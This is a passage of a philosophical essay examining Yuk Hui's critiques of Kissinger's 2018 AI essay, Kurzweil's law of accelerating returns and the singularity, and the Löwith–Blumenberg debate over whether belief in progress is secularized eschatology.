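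This is an extreme form of the idea that a technology belongs to the culture that produced it, and the history of the past century counts against it. Japan, South Korea and China kept the machines, improved them and sold them back to the West. Hui shares neither Spengler's fatalism nor his belief in cultural souls, and he could answer that modernization changed these societies until the technology became theirs as well. But if a technology can become so well established in places with other ideas about the cosmos, its European origin is a poor reason for calling it Western today.

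### What the young Kissinger thought of fate

Hui connects Kissinger with Spengler by relying on Kissinger's undergraduate thesis, *The Meaning of History*, which was written at Harvard in 1950 and discusses Spengler, the historian Arnold Toynbee and Kant. Hui quotes a gloomy passage in which Kissinger writes that life is suffering, that no civilization has yet been permanent, and that all this is "the fatedness of history". Hui concludes that Kissinger regards the Enlightenment as one more stage on the way to the West's destiny.

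In the next sentence of the thesis, which begins with "But", Kissinger rejects Spengler's view that life has no meaning beyond its visible course of growth and decay. He then argues, drawing on Kant, that events look inevitable only in retrospect, that people act believing they have a choice, and that they cannot learn what to do from a law of decline. He wrote, "Necessity describes the past but freedom rules the future." The thesis is largely an argument against the fatalism that Hui finds in it.

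Hui took the quotation from a book about Kissinger's foreign policy, and he mentions that the thesis dealt with freedom as well as determinism. He had some excuse for missing the context, because the first complete edition of the thesis appeared more than seventy years after Kissinger wrote it, according to Next Chapter Booksellers' *The Meaning of History*.

There is also evidence on Hui's side. The young Kissinger admired Spengler and allowed that his predictions were perhaps correct. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Oswald Spengler*, Kissinger later gave President Nixon a copy of *The Decline of the West*. So he probably did fear decline, but the 2018 essay reads as though he didn't think it was fated, since it ends with a plea to begin soon. Spengler's *Man and Technics* ends by praising a Roman soldier who died at his post in Pompeii because nobody had remembered to relieve him. Kissinger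 probably would not have proposed a presidential commission if he had shared that fatalism.

### Heidegger and the end of the timeline

Hui thinks Heidegger's "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking" gives a better account of what is ending. (Hui dates the text to 1967, but the translators of Heidegger (2010), a closely related piece, date the original lecture to 1964.) By the end of philosophy Heidegger meant its completion. Philosophers had opened up domains of reality, such as nature or history, and the sciences then took over the study of them. As Richard Polt explains in *Heidegger critica a cibernética*, Heidegger thought philosophers could no longer open new domains. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, would coordinate the existing ones, and so was replacing philosophy as a kind of master science.

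In the passage Hui quotes, Heidegger concludes that the end of philosophy is the beginning of a worldwide civilization based on Western European thought. If that is right, Kissinger misdescribed the problem. He saw AI as a technology without a philosophy, but Heidegger would have said it already has one, which is to arrange everything so that people can calculate and control it. A commission that gave AI a set of principles would not change that philosophy, and might well treat the principles as one more thing to engineer.

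Hui then connects Heidegger's world-civilization to his own global time-axis, which ends in the singularity. He thinks humanism drives the world toward that end. In his view, human beings want to remake themselves as gods and expect machines to complete the change. He counts transhumanists as humanists of this kind, since they want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He also counts the neoreactionaries, although they consider themselves anti-humanists, because he believes their wish for a purifying catastrophe is a wish to save the human being through destruction.

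Kissinger differs from the others in this group because he dreads what they look forward to. Hui's argument applies to him only where it concerns the timeline, and that part is unevenly supported. Hui has good historical evidence that governments rank their countries as ahead or behind, and AI has added to it. It is less clear that the line must have a final point. Kissinger named none, and plenty of people who believe in progress imagine it going on indefinitely. Heidegger's work also doesn't help to decide how capable machines will become. Hui does not address Kissinger's passing remark that AI systems analyse new data and then try to improve themselves, although this is a claim about how certain programs work and could be checked by examining them.

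### Speed and velocity

If the timeline leads somewhere bad, the obvious advice is to slow down, as the sociologist Hartmut Rosa has proposed. Land's advice was to speed up. Hui wants neither, and he explains why with some school physics. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes:

a = (v₂ − v₁) / t

Velocity is speed in a particular direction, so a car going round a bend at a steady 20 metres per second is accelerating. If it takes five seconds to turn from north to east, its average acceleration is about 5.7 metres per second squared, the same as if it had sped up from 20 to about 48 metres per second on a straight road in that time. Hui suggests that accelerationists have considered only increases in speed. Technology could also accelerate by changing direction, and the future could then branch.

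Hui uses history to argue that going faster does not by itself lead anywhere new. The followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early French socialist, believed that industry and railways would distribute goods more evenly and so make socialism possible. Walter Benjamin later remarked that they had foreseen the world economy but not the class struggle. Hui adds that a good railway can just as well deepen inequality, because it moves capital more efficiently. He makes a similar point about China, where more bandwidth and data storage made it possible to build social credit systems, which rate how trustworthy people and firms are. Hui thinks these systems stabilized the existing order.

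The distinction is useful because arguments about AI often come down to whether it should develop faster or slower. Kissinger's essay is a partial exception, since he wanted AI research to take account of history and philosophy, a request about the direction of that research.

But the comparison assumes that technology can change direction, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks technology has only one possible line of development thinks it is like a train, which can speed up, brake or reverse but cannot turn, and a formula for the motion of cars will not change their mind. Hui would have to show that other lines of development are possible, with working examples of AI or something like it that rest on different foundations. His history of Chinese thought about technology, in *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, is meant as a start, but it deals mostly with ideas.

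Hui also does not say who would redirect technological development. He concedes that China or Russia would lose their competitive edge if they slowed down, and he cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. His answer is that "true philosophical thinking" is the only possible response, which would be of little practical use to a defence minister. If one country chose a different path, rivals that stayed on the current one would see it as having fallen behind.

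### Herder and the risks of pluralism

Hui's alternative to a single path of technological development is technodiversity, and he looks for a precursor to it in Herder, a Lutheran pastor who had studied under Kant. In 1774 Herder published a book attacking how Enlightenment writers told the history of humanity. He argued that no common scale can capture the experiences, values and feelings of different cultures. He complained that Voltaire was too eager to classify other peoples using the general methods of science. Hui acknowledges that Voltaire admired China's long history and an emperor who was expert in astronomy.

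Many historians regard Herder as a founder of German nationalism. Hui prefers the reading of Isaiah Berlin and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who saw him as a pluralist who valued local ways of life without giving each people a fixed essence, and who considered all cultures equal. Hui calls this pluralism only a first step, because sympathy for other cultures still leaves everyone using the same machines. He wants cultural differences to change how people think about technology and what they do with it.

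Hui knows that this can go wrong. He warns against nostalgia for tradition and recalls that philosophers of Japan's Kyoto School defended total war as a way to overcome modernity. One of his own sources also illustrates the danger. In a footnote, he mentions that Hans-Georg Gadamer praised Herder in a May 1941 lecture at the German Institute in occupied Paris.

The Spanish philosopher Montserrat Crespín Perales (2021) presses this point in *La encrucijada de la filosofía humanística de la tecnología*. She compares Hui's project with a symposium on "overcoming modernity" that Japanese intellectuals held in July 1942, and asks whether his version can avoid the same outcome. She also accuses him of self-orientalism, meaning that he presents East Asian thought as the exotic opposite of Europe to readers who find it fascinating but know little about it. Her best evidence is that Hui draws on Kyoto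 School thinkers close to Heidegger but passes over Tosaka Jun, a sharp critic of the school who had also written on technology.

The comparison with wartime Japan seems too harsh. Hui rejects any simple return to tradition. *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of his later book *Art and Cosmotechnics* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, observes that he does not want to replace Western universalism with a Chinese one either. The complaint about Tosaka is harder to dismiss. If Japanese philosophers disagreed this sharply about technology, it is difficult to say what a Japanese way of thinking about it would be, and the same goes for a Chinese one.

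### A defence of the universal

Hui is suspicious of the word "humanity". He quotes Schmitt's adaptation of a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". Empires did claim to act for humanity while they robbed people. A defender of the Enlightenment can accept this and still hold that a claim's truth does not depend on how it spread. Vaccination reached some countries with colonial armies, and it still prevents smallpox. Moral claims can spread in a similar way. The leaders of the Haitian Revolution invoked France's declaration of rights against French slavery. They could do so because its words covered more people than many of its drafters had in mind.

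Kissinger had used a related argument against Spengler in 1950. He thought it arbitrary to confine an idea's meaning to the culture that produced it, because later civilizations adopt old ideas, build on them, and change as a result. If he was right, a programmer in Shenzhen who cares about free speech is not living on another culture's timeline, because the idea is as much hers as anyone's.

Hui's own argument also relies on a universal principle. He praises Herder for affirming the equality of all cultures, and that principle cannot be just one culture's custom, since many traditions have ranked their neighbours below themselves. His objection to colonialism likewise has force because colonialism wronged people who were entitled to better treatment wherever they lived.

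Hui cites a survey by the Free University of Berlin in which 80 percent of Chinese respondents approved of social credit systems and 1 percent opposed them. He does not consider the 1 percent, who disagree with their own culture. A world of many technologies might protect cultures from one another, but someone who does not want the local system to rate her needs protection from her neighbours. That protection has to rest on a principle that does not depend on what most of them think.

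Hui partly answers this. He criticizes relativists for rejecting the universal, but he objects to treating it as something that some people already possess and others lack, when it is only one dimension of existence. He is therefore not a crude relativist. However, he does not say which norms hold everywhere, and he set a fuller account aside as beyond the scope of the essay. Without that account, it is hard to say when the difference between two technologies is diversity worth protecting and when one of them is worse for the people who live under it.

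### The concerns that Hui leaves alone

Hui writes that Kissinger ends by calling on the United States to prioritize AI research as a matter of immediate national concern, which makes a request to understand AI sound like a request to build more of it. Kissinger asked for a national effort to explore what AI is and what it implies, "above all, from the point of view of relating AI to humanistic traditions". A few lines earlier, he complained that governments study AI for its uses in security and intelligence and neglect its effects on the human condition.

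The misreading has some basis, because Kissinger had just remarked that other countries had made AI a major national project. Crespín Perales also finds a fear of falling behind in this remark and is sure that Kissinger had China in mind. But the reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology saw the essay as a rare case of a foreign policy expert focusing on a problem other than China. Kissinger may well have had both motives, but he said which came first, and Hui's summary omits this.

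Hui also does not discuss AlphaGo, AlphaZero or any of the three concerns. He asks instead why AI should look like the fate of the whole species. This approach does reveal a gap in Kissinger's argument. Kissinger called for a guiding philosophy and for humanistic traditions without saying whose, and Hui immediately asks which history and which philosophy he means. Anyone who works on alignment has to face that question, since a system built to follow human values will follow somebody's version of them. Kissinger partly saw the problem, noting that whole academic disciplines exist because people cannot agree on what "ethical" and "reasonable" mean. Yet he then proposed an American commission to develop a national vision.

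Kissinger's essay contained a comparison that would have helped Hui. Kissinger asked whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who met a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. What he imagined happening to everyone is already part of the history of the Incas' descendants, and Hui's account of globalization begins from such encounters with a stronger, unintelligible power.

Go would have been an even better example for Hui. It is a Chinese game, and Kissinger says that people played it to learn about more than Go. The engineers kept only the part that a computer can score. This is very close to Heidegger's enframing, and Hui could have compared it with his story of the butcher whose skill with a knife taught a duke how to live. Another tradition might have wanted a Go program to teach well, and judged it by what its pupils came to understand. That would be a small but real case of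 technodiversity, and it would also address Kissinger's fear of machines that win without being able to explain how.

Because Hui does not discuss the machines, he cannot say how far such differences would go. If his programme succeeded, people in Lagos, Kyoto and Quito might build AI systems based on quite different ideas about knowledge and the good life. Each system could still misinterpret its instructions, and if each learned from data roughly as AlphaZero learned from its games, each might give answers that its own makers could not explain. Systems with different designs would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, but they would also be harder to inspect, because researchers who understood one kind might have to start again with the next. Weighing that benefit against that difficulty requires knowing how learning machines work and which of their features depend on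 choices people could have made differently. Hui wrote that the history of reason from Leibniz to machine learning would have to be told differently, and he left that task to *Recursivity and Contingency*, published later the same year.

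## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the objection that it treats history as nature

Unlike Kissinger, Ray Kurzweil names a final point on the timeline and dates it to 2045. Kurzweil, an American inventor whose early work included machines that recognize text and speech, arrives at the date by treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applying one law of growth to both.

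Hui objected to Kurzweil's vision in a 2020 interview. The same year, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari used Hui's concepts to argue that Kurzweil passes off the work of particular people and companies as a process of nature. That could be a reason to distrust Kurzweil's forecast or what people use it to justify. Many of Kurzweil's critics don't distinguish between these objections, although a forecast can be sound without justifying anything.

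### The law and the six epochs

Kurzweil (2005) recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* that, as an inventor in the 1970s, he noticed that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began to chart how quickly electronics improved. From these charts he developed what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In an essay of that name, Kurzweil (2001) explains that people use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each stage arrives sooner. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips. Companies also spend more on improving computers as computers become more useful, which speeds up progress further.

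Kurzweil applies the law to far more than chips. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which stores information in a new form. Information was stored first in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, then in brains, and is now stored in technology. In the fifth epoch people merge with their machines, and in the sixth their intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes ordinary matter so that it can compute. He calls this outcome "the destiny of the universe".

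Kurzweil places the singularity in the fifth epoch. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to have expanded their intelligence millions of times over by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity, which in this case is the rate of progress. Kurzweil, however, says that growth will stay finite and that he uses the word as a metaphor for a change too great for people to comprehend with their present minds. He is also much more willing than Vinge to describe life after the singularity.

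### What a dollar buys

Kurzweil's main evidence is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says the number has risen from 0.000007 in 1939 to about half a trillion. The growth continued as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

If something doubles every T years, it grows over t years by a factor of

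2^(t/T)

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about 262,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Kurzweil puts the actual gain at about 11,200-fold, which is one doubling about every sixteen months.

An error of that size would set Kurzweil's forecast back by only about six years, because computers make up a factor of 23 in that time at one doubling every sixteen months. He had already used this kind of reasoning in 2001, when he said that even a very large mistake about the brain's computing power would move his dates by relatively few years.

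The slower rate weakens his theory more. In 2001 he claimed that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years before 1950 to two years until 1966 and then to one. He had plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the line curved upward. When he discussed the 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he called the trend an "absolutely straight line". A straight line on that scale still means extraordinary growth, but with a constant doubling time instead of the shrinking one he had claimed.

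### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, so that judges exchanging text messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Most specialists once thought this far too optimistic. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s or 2050s when he began his book, but by May 2022 their consensus had moved to 2029. By late 2026 Kurzweil's date looked fairly ordinary, and some leaders of major AI laboratories expected human-level systems by 2029 or sooner. He deserves credit for setting the date so early and keeping to it.

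The progress that made Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 look reasonable is less direct evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045. His singularity requires people to join their brains to computers, and a better language model is weak evidence that anyone can do this safely. People who expect an intelligence explosion around 2030 may also wonder why superhuman machines would need another fifteen years to bring about the singularity.

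Even if 2029 turns out to be right, Kurzweil may have been right partly for the wrong reasons. He thought the most promising way to write the software of intelligence was to scan the human brain and copy its design, and in 2005 he expected effective models of it by the mid-2020s. Researchers got much further by training artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous amounts of text. (In 2001 he had mentioned trained networks that read the world's literature as another possible route.)

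Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power required also vary. In 2005 he put it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a working simulation of the brain. On Science Friday he said he had reached 2029 by assuming about a trillion, which is ten thousand times less, though he may have meant the computing power that one dollar would buy. If such different estimates lead to the same year, his prediction probably depends partly on judgement as well as on the curve.

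### Objections to the curves

Kurzweil's boldest chart covers the whole history of life. He lists milestones such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and plots the time between each milestone and the one before. The gaps shrink from two billion years to 14 years. An obvious objection is that he chose the milestones himself. Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend when he combined fifteen lists, most of them by other people, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped events from such lists into 28 clusters, and the trend remained.

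This answers the charge of hand-picking, but the fifteen lists could share a bias that combining them would not remove. A historian who knows more about recent times might record milestones 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago, and so on toward the present. The gap after each milestone is about 54 percent of its age, so the chart would show a smooth acceleration even if nothing had sped up. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have found history accelerating toward 1500. Modis himself did not share Kurzweil's conclusion. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the milestones and inferred that the pace of change had already peaked.

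The computing chart is much stronger, because engineers can measure calculations per dollar. Critics usually accept the past growth but doubt that it can continue, since exponential growth tends to exhaust some resource it depends on, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. He argues that when one technology levels off, engineers switch to another, as they have done at least four times in computing. He thinks the physical limits on computation will not matter in this century.

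This is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to stop when transistors cannot shrink further. Kurzweil can also point to the human genome. In 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, yet researchers finished within about fifteen years. But four successful switches do not guarantee a fifth, and the details are hard to predict. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Computing kept improving, but mostly on silicon chips, many of them specialized for AI.

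A less familiar objection concerns the equations. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil lets W stand for knowledge of how to build computers and V for computing power per unit of cost. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

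which is exponential growth. When he adds the growing sums that people spend on computing, the rate of growth rises too.

The predicted growth depends almost entirely on the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles the rate of discovery. Replacing W on the right-hand side with W^a shows why. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a true mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considers this case and finds it hard to imagine in a finite world. If a is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. With a = ½, for example, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last one.

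Kurzweil thinks his assumption is cautious because inventions often multiply one another's effects. But discoveries may also get harder once people have made the easy ones. The record in computing suggests that he was roughly right about that field, though ever more money and engineers helped. We can't infer from it what a is for medicine or brain surgery, let alone for "evolution" as a whole. Natural selection and chip design are different processes, and calling both evolution doesn't show that they follow the same equation.

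These objections have nothing to do with the West, capitalism or cosmology, so they would apply to the curves whatever philosophical tradition their author came from.

### Gardels's question and Hui's answer

Hui did not discuss Kurzweil's curves in his interview with Gardels, which Noema published in June 2020. He mentioned Kurzweil once, to say that he opposed the "unified global system" represented by transhumanists such as Kurzweil and Thiel. The pairing is awkward because Thiel has repeatedly denied that technology advances by itself. The description suits Kurzweil better, since he writes of a single human-machine civilization in which machines pool knowledge and which eventually fills the universe.

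Hui objects to the idea that everything converges on one end. He told Noema that Western philosophers have often looked for a final reality, such as Hegel's absolute spirit, and have imagined knowledge progressing toward it. Daoists, in his account, think it makes no sense to ask about an endpoint, because there is always something beyond it. He allows that such broad generalizations have exceptions. Kurzweil adds the idea of a final destination to his data. A Daoist could accept every point on his computing chart, and even extend the line to 2045, without supposing that the universe had been heading there since the first atoms.

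When Gardels asked for a Chinese alternative, Hui responded by asking how Chinese thought could provide a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress, which need not mean more advanced machines. He added that people had joked about "Daoist robots" and organic AI, and that he took the jokes as invitations to reflect. He said philosophers should now ask what can happen instead of what will happen.

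Hui had no design for a rival to the computer. He can deny that the singularity is humanity's destiny without one, but his belief in other lines of technology still needs a working example.

He came closest with medicine. Modern Western medicine, he said, treats the body as a mechanism, whereas traditional Chinese medicine tries to restore its harmony. The malaria drug artemisinin shows both the promise and the limits of this example. In the early 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou found a useful hint in a fourth-century recipe for preparing sweet wormwood. Her team then used ordinary laboratory methods to extract the active compound, and tested it on animals and patients to find out whether it worked.

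Hui asked Gardels for "a multiplicity of starting points", and artemisinin fits that description. But a reply to Kurzweil would have to show that different starting points lead to different end points, which is less clear.

### Vaccari's use of cosmotechnics

Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, applies Hui's concept of cosmotechnics to the singularity in more detail than Hui did. He starts from substantivism, the view that technology is a force that follows its own laws and carries values with it. Its best-known defender, the French thinker Jacques Ellul, described technology in 1954 as a system that grows by itself and spreads everywhere. Ellul thought people could not keep its good side and suppress the bad, and he meant this as a warning. Vaccari thinks Silicon Valley adopted the same picture as good news, and he calls this optimistic version neosubstantivism.

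Ellul still treated technology and nature as opposites, but Vaccari argues that Ellul's successors have given up the distinction. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, calls the world's network of machines the seventh kingdom of nature. Kurzweil goes further by making technology one of the epochs in the development of the cosmos. In Vaccari's view, technology has thus taken over a role that people used to give to God or natural forces.

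Vaccari calls this outlook a cosmotechnics. The term fits well because Kurzweil uses the building of machines to connect a picture of the universe with a view of how people ought to act. Hui usually looks for cosmotechnics in traditions that modern technology has displaced, but Vaccari finds one in present-day California, where people are using it to raise money.

He then turns to economics. In the eighteenth century the Physiocrats, a school of French economists, and later Adam Smith described markets as self-regulating systems, and others concluded that governments should leave them alone. More recently, Michael Rothschild compared capitalism to an ecosystem and wrote that it "just happened". If technology is evolution and markets are how it evolves, regulation seems to interfere with nature. Vaccari attributes this defence of free markets to Kurzweil, but the passage he quotes is Rothschild's.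 Kurzweil did title a section of his 2005 book "The Singularity as Economic Imperative", so the attribution has some basis.

Vaccari calls the result "hopeful passivity", in which most people can only wait for machines to improve their lives while a few entrepreneurs shape history. He points out that this is inconsistent, because technology cannot both follow its own course and depend on a heroic founder. He also thinks the story is vague enough to fit any new product, and that a clever prophet picks a date near enough to excite his audience but too distant to be refuted soon.

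Some of this is unfair to Kurzweil. His prediction that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules he agreed in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, is not vague. Vaccari also says that transhumanism, in merging with Silicon Valley, has dropped any promise of general benefit and kept only the claim of inevitability. But Kurzweil still makes that promise at length. In 2024 he wrote that life will be far better by 2045 if people can meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges, and that their survival is in question if they fail. In his account, people have a good deal of say in how the singularity goes but very little in whether it happens.

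### Simondon's alternative

Vaccari proposes replacing Kurzweil's picture with one from Gilbert Simondon, the philosopher from whom Hui learned to take technical objects seriously. Simondon complained that craftsmen had once experienced progress in their own work, but people had begun to think of it abstractly, as something cosmic that mathematicians measure. He wanted people to understand how machines work and develop.

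Simondon held that a machine improves through concretization, in which its parts come to work together and take on several functions at once. The cooling fins on an air-cooled engine, for example, can also stiffen the cylinder. Kurzweil treats the market as the natural means of such progress, but Simondon thought commerce often obstructs it by adding superfluous features and selling sealed products. On his view, a phone with a battery its owner can replace would be better than a sealed one, because other people could repair it and develop it further.

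Simondon also denied that machines and living things do the same work in different materials. He compared the human being to the conductor of an orchestra of machines, and Vaccari infers that nobody could copy a mind onto a computer, since mental life depends on the particular structure of a living body. If that is right, Kurzweil's plans for merging with machines are unlikely to work. But many philosophers think the structure could be reproduced in another material, and Vaccari does little to refute them. Simondon's view also would not rule out a very capable machine with no inner life.

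Simondon at least suggests what a better technology would be like, which Hui had not done for Gardels, but relying on him requires a concession that Hui may not want to make. Vaccari asks whether all cultures converge on a single kind of technology, and answers that technical development has a reality independent of culture, to which people attach many meanings and ways of working. Cultures would then differ in how they live with machines, but the machines would be subject to the same constraints everywhere. This is the weak reading of technodiversity, and under it the shared constraints might still allow superintelligence.

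Vaccari also admits that reforming technology along Simondon's lines would require strong public institutions, which he thinks free markets are weakening.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Vaccari claims that the singularity is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Believers found companies and keep investing when the market falls, and their work makes the prediction more likely to come true. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which runs a programme for start-ups, in 2008 and later joined Google. Vaccari describes how this effect could work but does not measure its size.

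Something similar may have happened with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Randy Isaac, then a head of research at IBM, called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil disagreed because his curve begins with the calculating machines used in the 1890 US census, decades before Moore's law. His answer is convincing for the early decades, when nobody could have been trying to stay on the curve, but less so for the later ones, when chipmakers planned their research around it and their expectations may have kept the trend going.

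Vaccari's claim that the prophecy fulfils itself counts against the idea that Kurzweil's forecast describes nature, but not against the forecast's accuracy. If the prophecy does fulfil itself, the forecast becomes more accurate. A bank run works in the same way. Depositors who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, and it fails. One depositor who stays calm cannot prevent the run, but a government that guarantees deposits can. The outcome is predictable but still depends on what people have arranged. If belief plays a large part in the growth of AI, that growth may also be open to collective decisions, even if no single company could stop it.

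The moral objection also holds if belief plays no part and the curve is a law of nature. Bacteria regularly evolve resistance to antibiotics, but that gives doctors no reason to promote it. Kurzweil would still have to show that the singularity would be good for people, and he cannot do that with a curve of calculations per dollar. Vaccari and Hui are right to insist on this, because calling something the destiny of the universe makes it sound as though the question were already settled.

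### Why Good's argument survives

Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on Kurzweil's epochs or curve, so someone who rejects all of Kurzweil's distinctive claims would still have to answer it. The argument would apply even if the milestones reflected the habits of historians, computing power per dollar stopped growing next year, and nobody ever connected a brain to the cloud. It would apply equally to a machine that took three centuries to build. Whether slower hardware would delay such a machine or limit what it could do depends on the machine's design and resources.

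Kurzweil's law depends on Good's idea that machines will improve their own designs, rather than the reverse. Kurzweil considers the objection that technical change must eventually become too fast for people to manage and so stop accelerating. He replies that by then machines will be improving their own designs, faster than unaided people can follow.

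## ChatGPT and the claim that the singularity is secularized end-times belief

Kurzweil's phrase "destiny of the universe" sounds religious, and critics have mocked the singularity for years as "the rapture of the nerds". Hui took up the comparison in a June 2023 essay for e-flux, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay connects the fear and excitement around the chatbot with eschatology, the doctrine that history moves toward a final event that gives it meaning.

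Hui introduces the comparison between the singularity and Christian end-times belief through Karl Löwith, who thought modern ideas of history were secularized Christian ones, and turns at once to Löwith's best-known critic, Hans Blumenberg. Later he writes that associating the singularity with theology doesn't help anyone understand AI. Yet he ends by asking people to give up the apocalyptic view of history.

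### The fear of being replaced

Classical philosophers treated *logos*, reason expressed in language, as the mark of a human being, and ChatGPT seemed to have acquired it. Some universities banned students from using ChatGPT for essays, and newspaper columnists announced the end of education. Hui asks why this invention caused such alarm. Trains, cars and aeroplanes also frightened people at first, yet few now fear that they will get out of control. People also did not mind when animals, and later steam engines, took over heavy labour.

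Hui's answer comes from Simondon. An artisan's tools could not guide themselves, so the artisan guided them with body and intelligence, which put a human being at the centre of the work. A machine that processes information organizes the work itself. People still think they command the machine but keep discovering that they do not, and Hui thinks much of the panic comes from this loss of position.

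Hui also blames the technology industry, which announces the end of one occupation after another while anxious workers ask which jobs will be left. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Talk of replacement also draws attention away from the people the machines still depend on. Companies hire low-paid workers in developing countries to check facial recognition scans and ChatGPT's answers, and Hui complains that Marxist critics who want more automation overlook these workers.

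This explains why someone might fear losing a job or a sense of being special better than it explains the fear of losing control. Some people expect AI to design better AI, but nobody expected trains to design faster trains. Also, few people fear cars today partly because governments spent a century adding driving tests, speed limits and seat belts, which suggests that the early fears had some basis.

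### Löwith and the end of history

Löwith was a German philosopher who studied under Heidegger. The Nazis drove him out because of his Jewish ancestry, and he taught in Japan before moving to the United States. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he worked backwards from the nineteenth century to the Bible to argue that modern interpretations of history are, in his publisher's summary, "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result".

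Löwith's *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short paper from the same year, begins with the Greeks. They saw growth and decay in nature and expected the same in politics, so they did not ask what history as a whole was for. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he said that Rome would one day meet the same fate, and the historian Polybius admired the remark as wise. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians instead expected history to reach an end that was both a stopping point (*finis*) and a goal (*telos*). This expectation, which Löwith calls an "eschatological compass", oriented them in time.

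Löwith dates the change to the years between two French books, Bishop Bossuet's of 1681 and Voltaire's of 1756. Bossuet told the history of the world from the creation to Charlemagne as the work of Providence. Voltaire continued from there, but put human will and reason in God's place. Löwith thinks Voltaire kept the expectation that the whole course of events leads to a future fulfilment. On this account, anyone who hopes that history is heading for a better world is still thinking as a Jew or a Christian.

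Hui says Löwith's thesis covers philosophers of history "from Hegel to Burckhardt". The Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt is an odd example, because Löwith admired him for refusing to look for a final goal in history.

Hui considers the end of history the most secular form of the apocalyptic view, citing Alexandre Kojève and Francis Fukuyama. Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, read history as people's struggle for recognition by others. In principle, history would end once a state recognized all its citizens as equals. He thought Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 had already established this principle, and that later wars and revolutions only spread it. Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, though he expected many more events to follow.

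Neither Fukuyama's nor Kojève's end of history matches the singularity very well, since both describe a settled condition and the singularity would be an upheaval. In 1992 Fukuyama argued that modern science gives history its direction, because states with better weapons and industry force the others to imitate them. This idea resembles Hui's global time-axis. Ten years later, in *Our Posthuman Future*, he accepted that history could not end while science continued, since biotechnology might alter the human nature that liberal democracy suits. By that reasoning, a singularity would restart history. Kojève's version left some room for cultural difference. After visiting Japan in 1959, he added a footnote suggesting that the Japanese had found their own way of living after history, and that Westerners might come to adopt it.

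### Blumenberg's objection

Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He pointed out that "secularization" had also been a legal term for the seizure of church property, as when German princes divided up bishoprics in 1803. Calling progress secularized eschatology therefore suggests theft. Blumenberg asked anyone making this accusation to prove it as they would in court, by identifying the property, showing that it originally belonged to Christianity, and showing that somebody took it.

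He thought the case failed from the start because the two ideas differ too much. In Christian eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extend into the future something they already see around them. The feelings differ as well. The first Christians longed for their Lord's return, but the Church was soon praying for the end to be postponed, and by the time anyone believed in progress, the end inspired more dread than hope.

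Blumenberg also found other sources for the idea of progress, none of which required belief in the Last Judgement. Astronomers had learned that measurements gathered over many generations gave more accurate results than those from a single lifetime. Scientists who broke with Aristotle could point to what they had discovered since, and French writers argued that modern literature need not defer to the ancients.

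Blumenberg argued that progress so often sounds like a faith because Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. When they stopped accepting the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and used the idea of progress to answer it instead. Blumenberg called this reoccupation. There was evidence for the modest idea that knowledge accumulates, but not enough to support using that idea to explain the purpose of all history.

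The dispute has never been fully settled. Torbidoni, who re-evaluates it, contrasts Löwith's idea of transposition, in which modern thinkers moved the Christian history of salvation into this world, with Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, since both trace Europeans' habit of looking for a meaning in history as a whole to Christianity. *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019) partly supports Blumenberg but also examines how to build on his work without repeating his errors.

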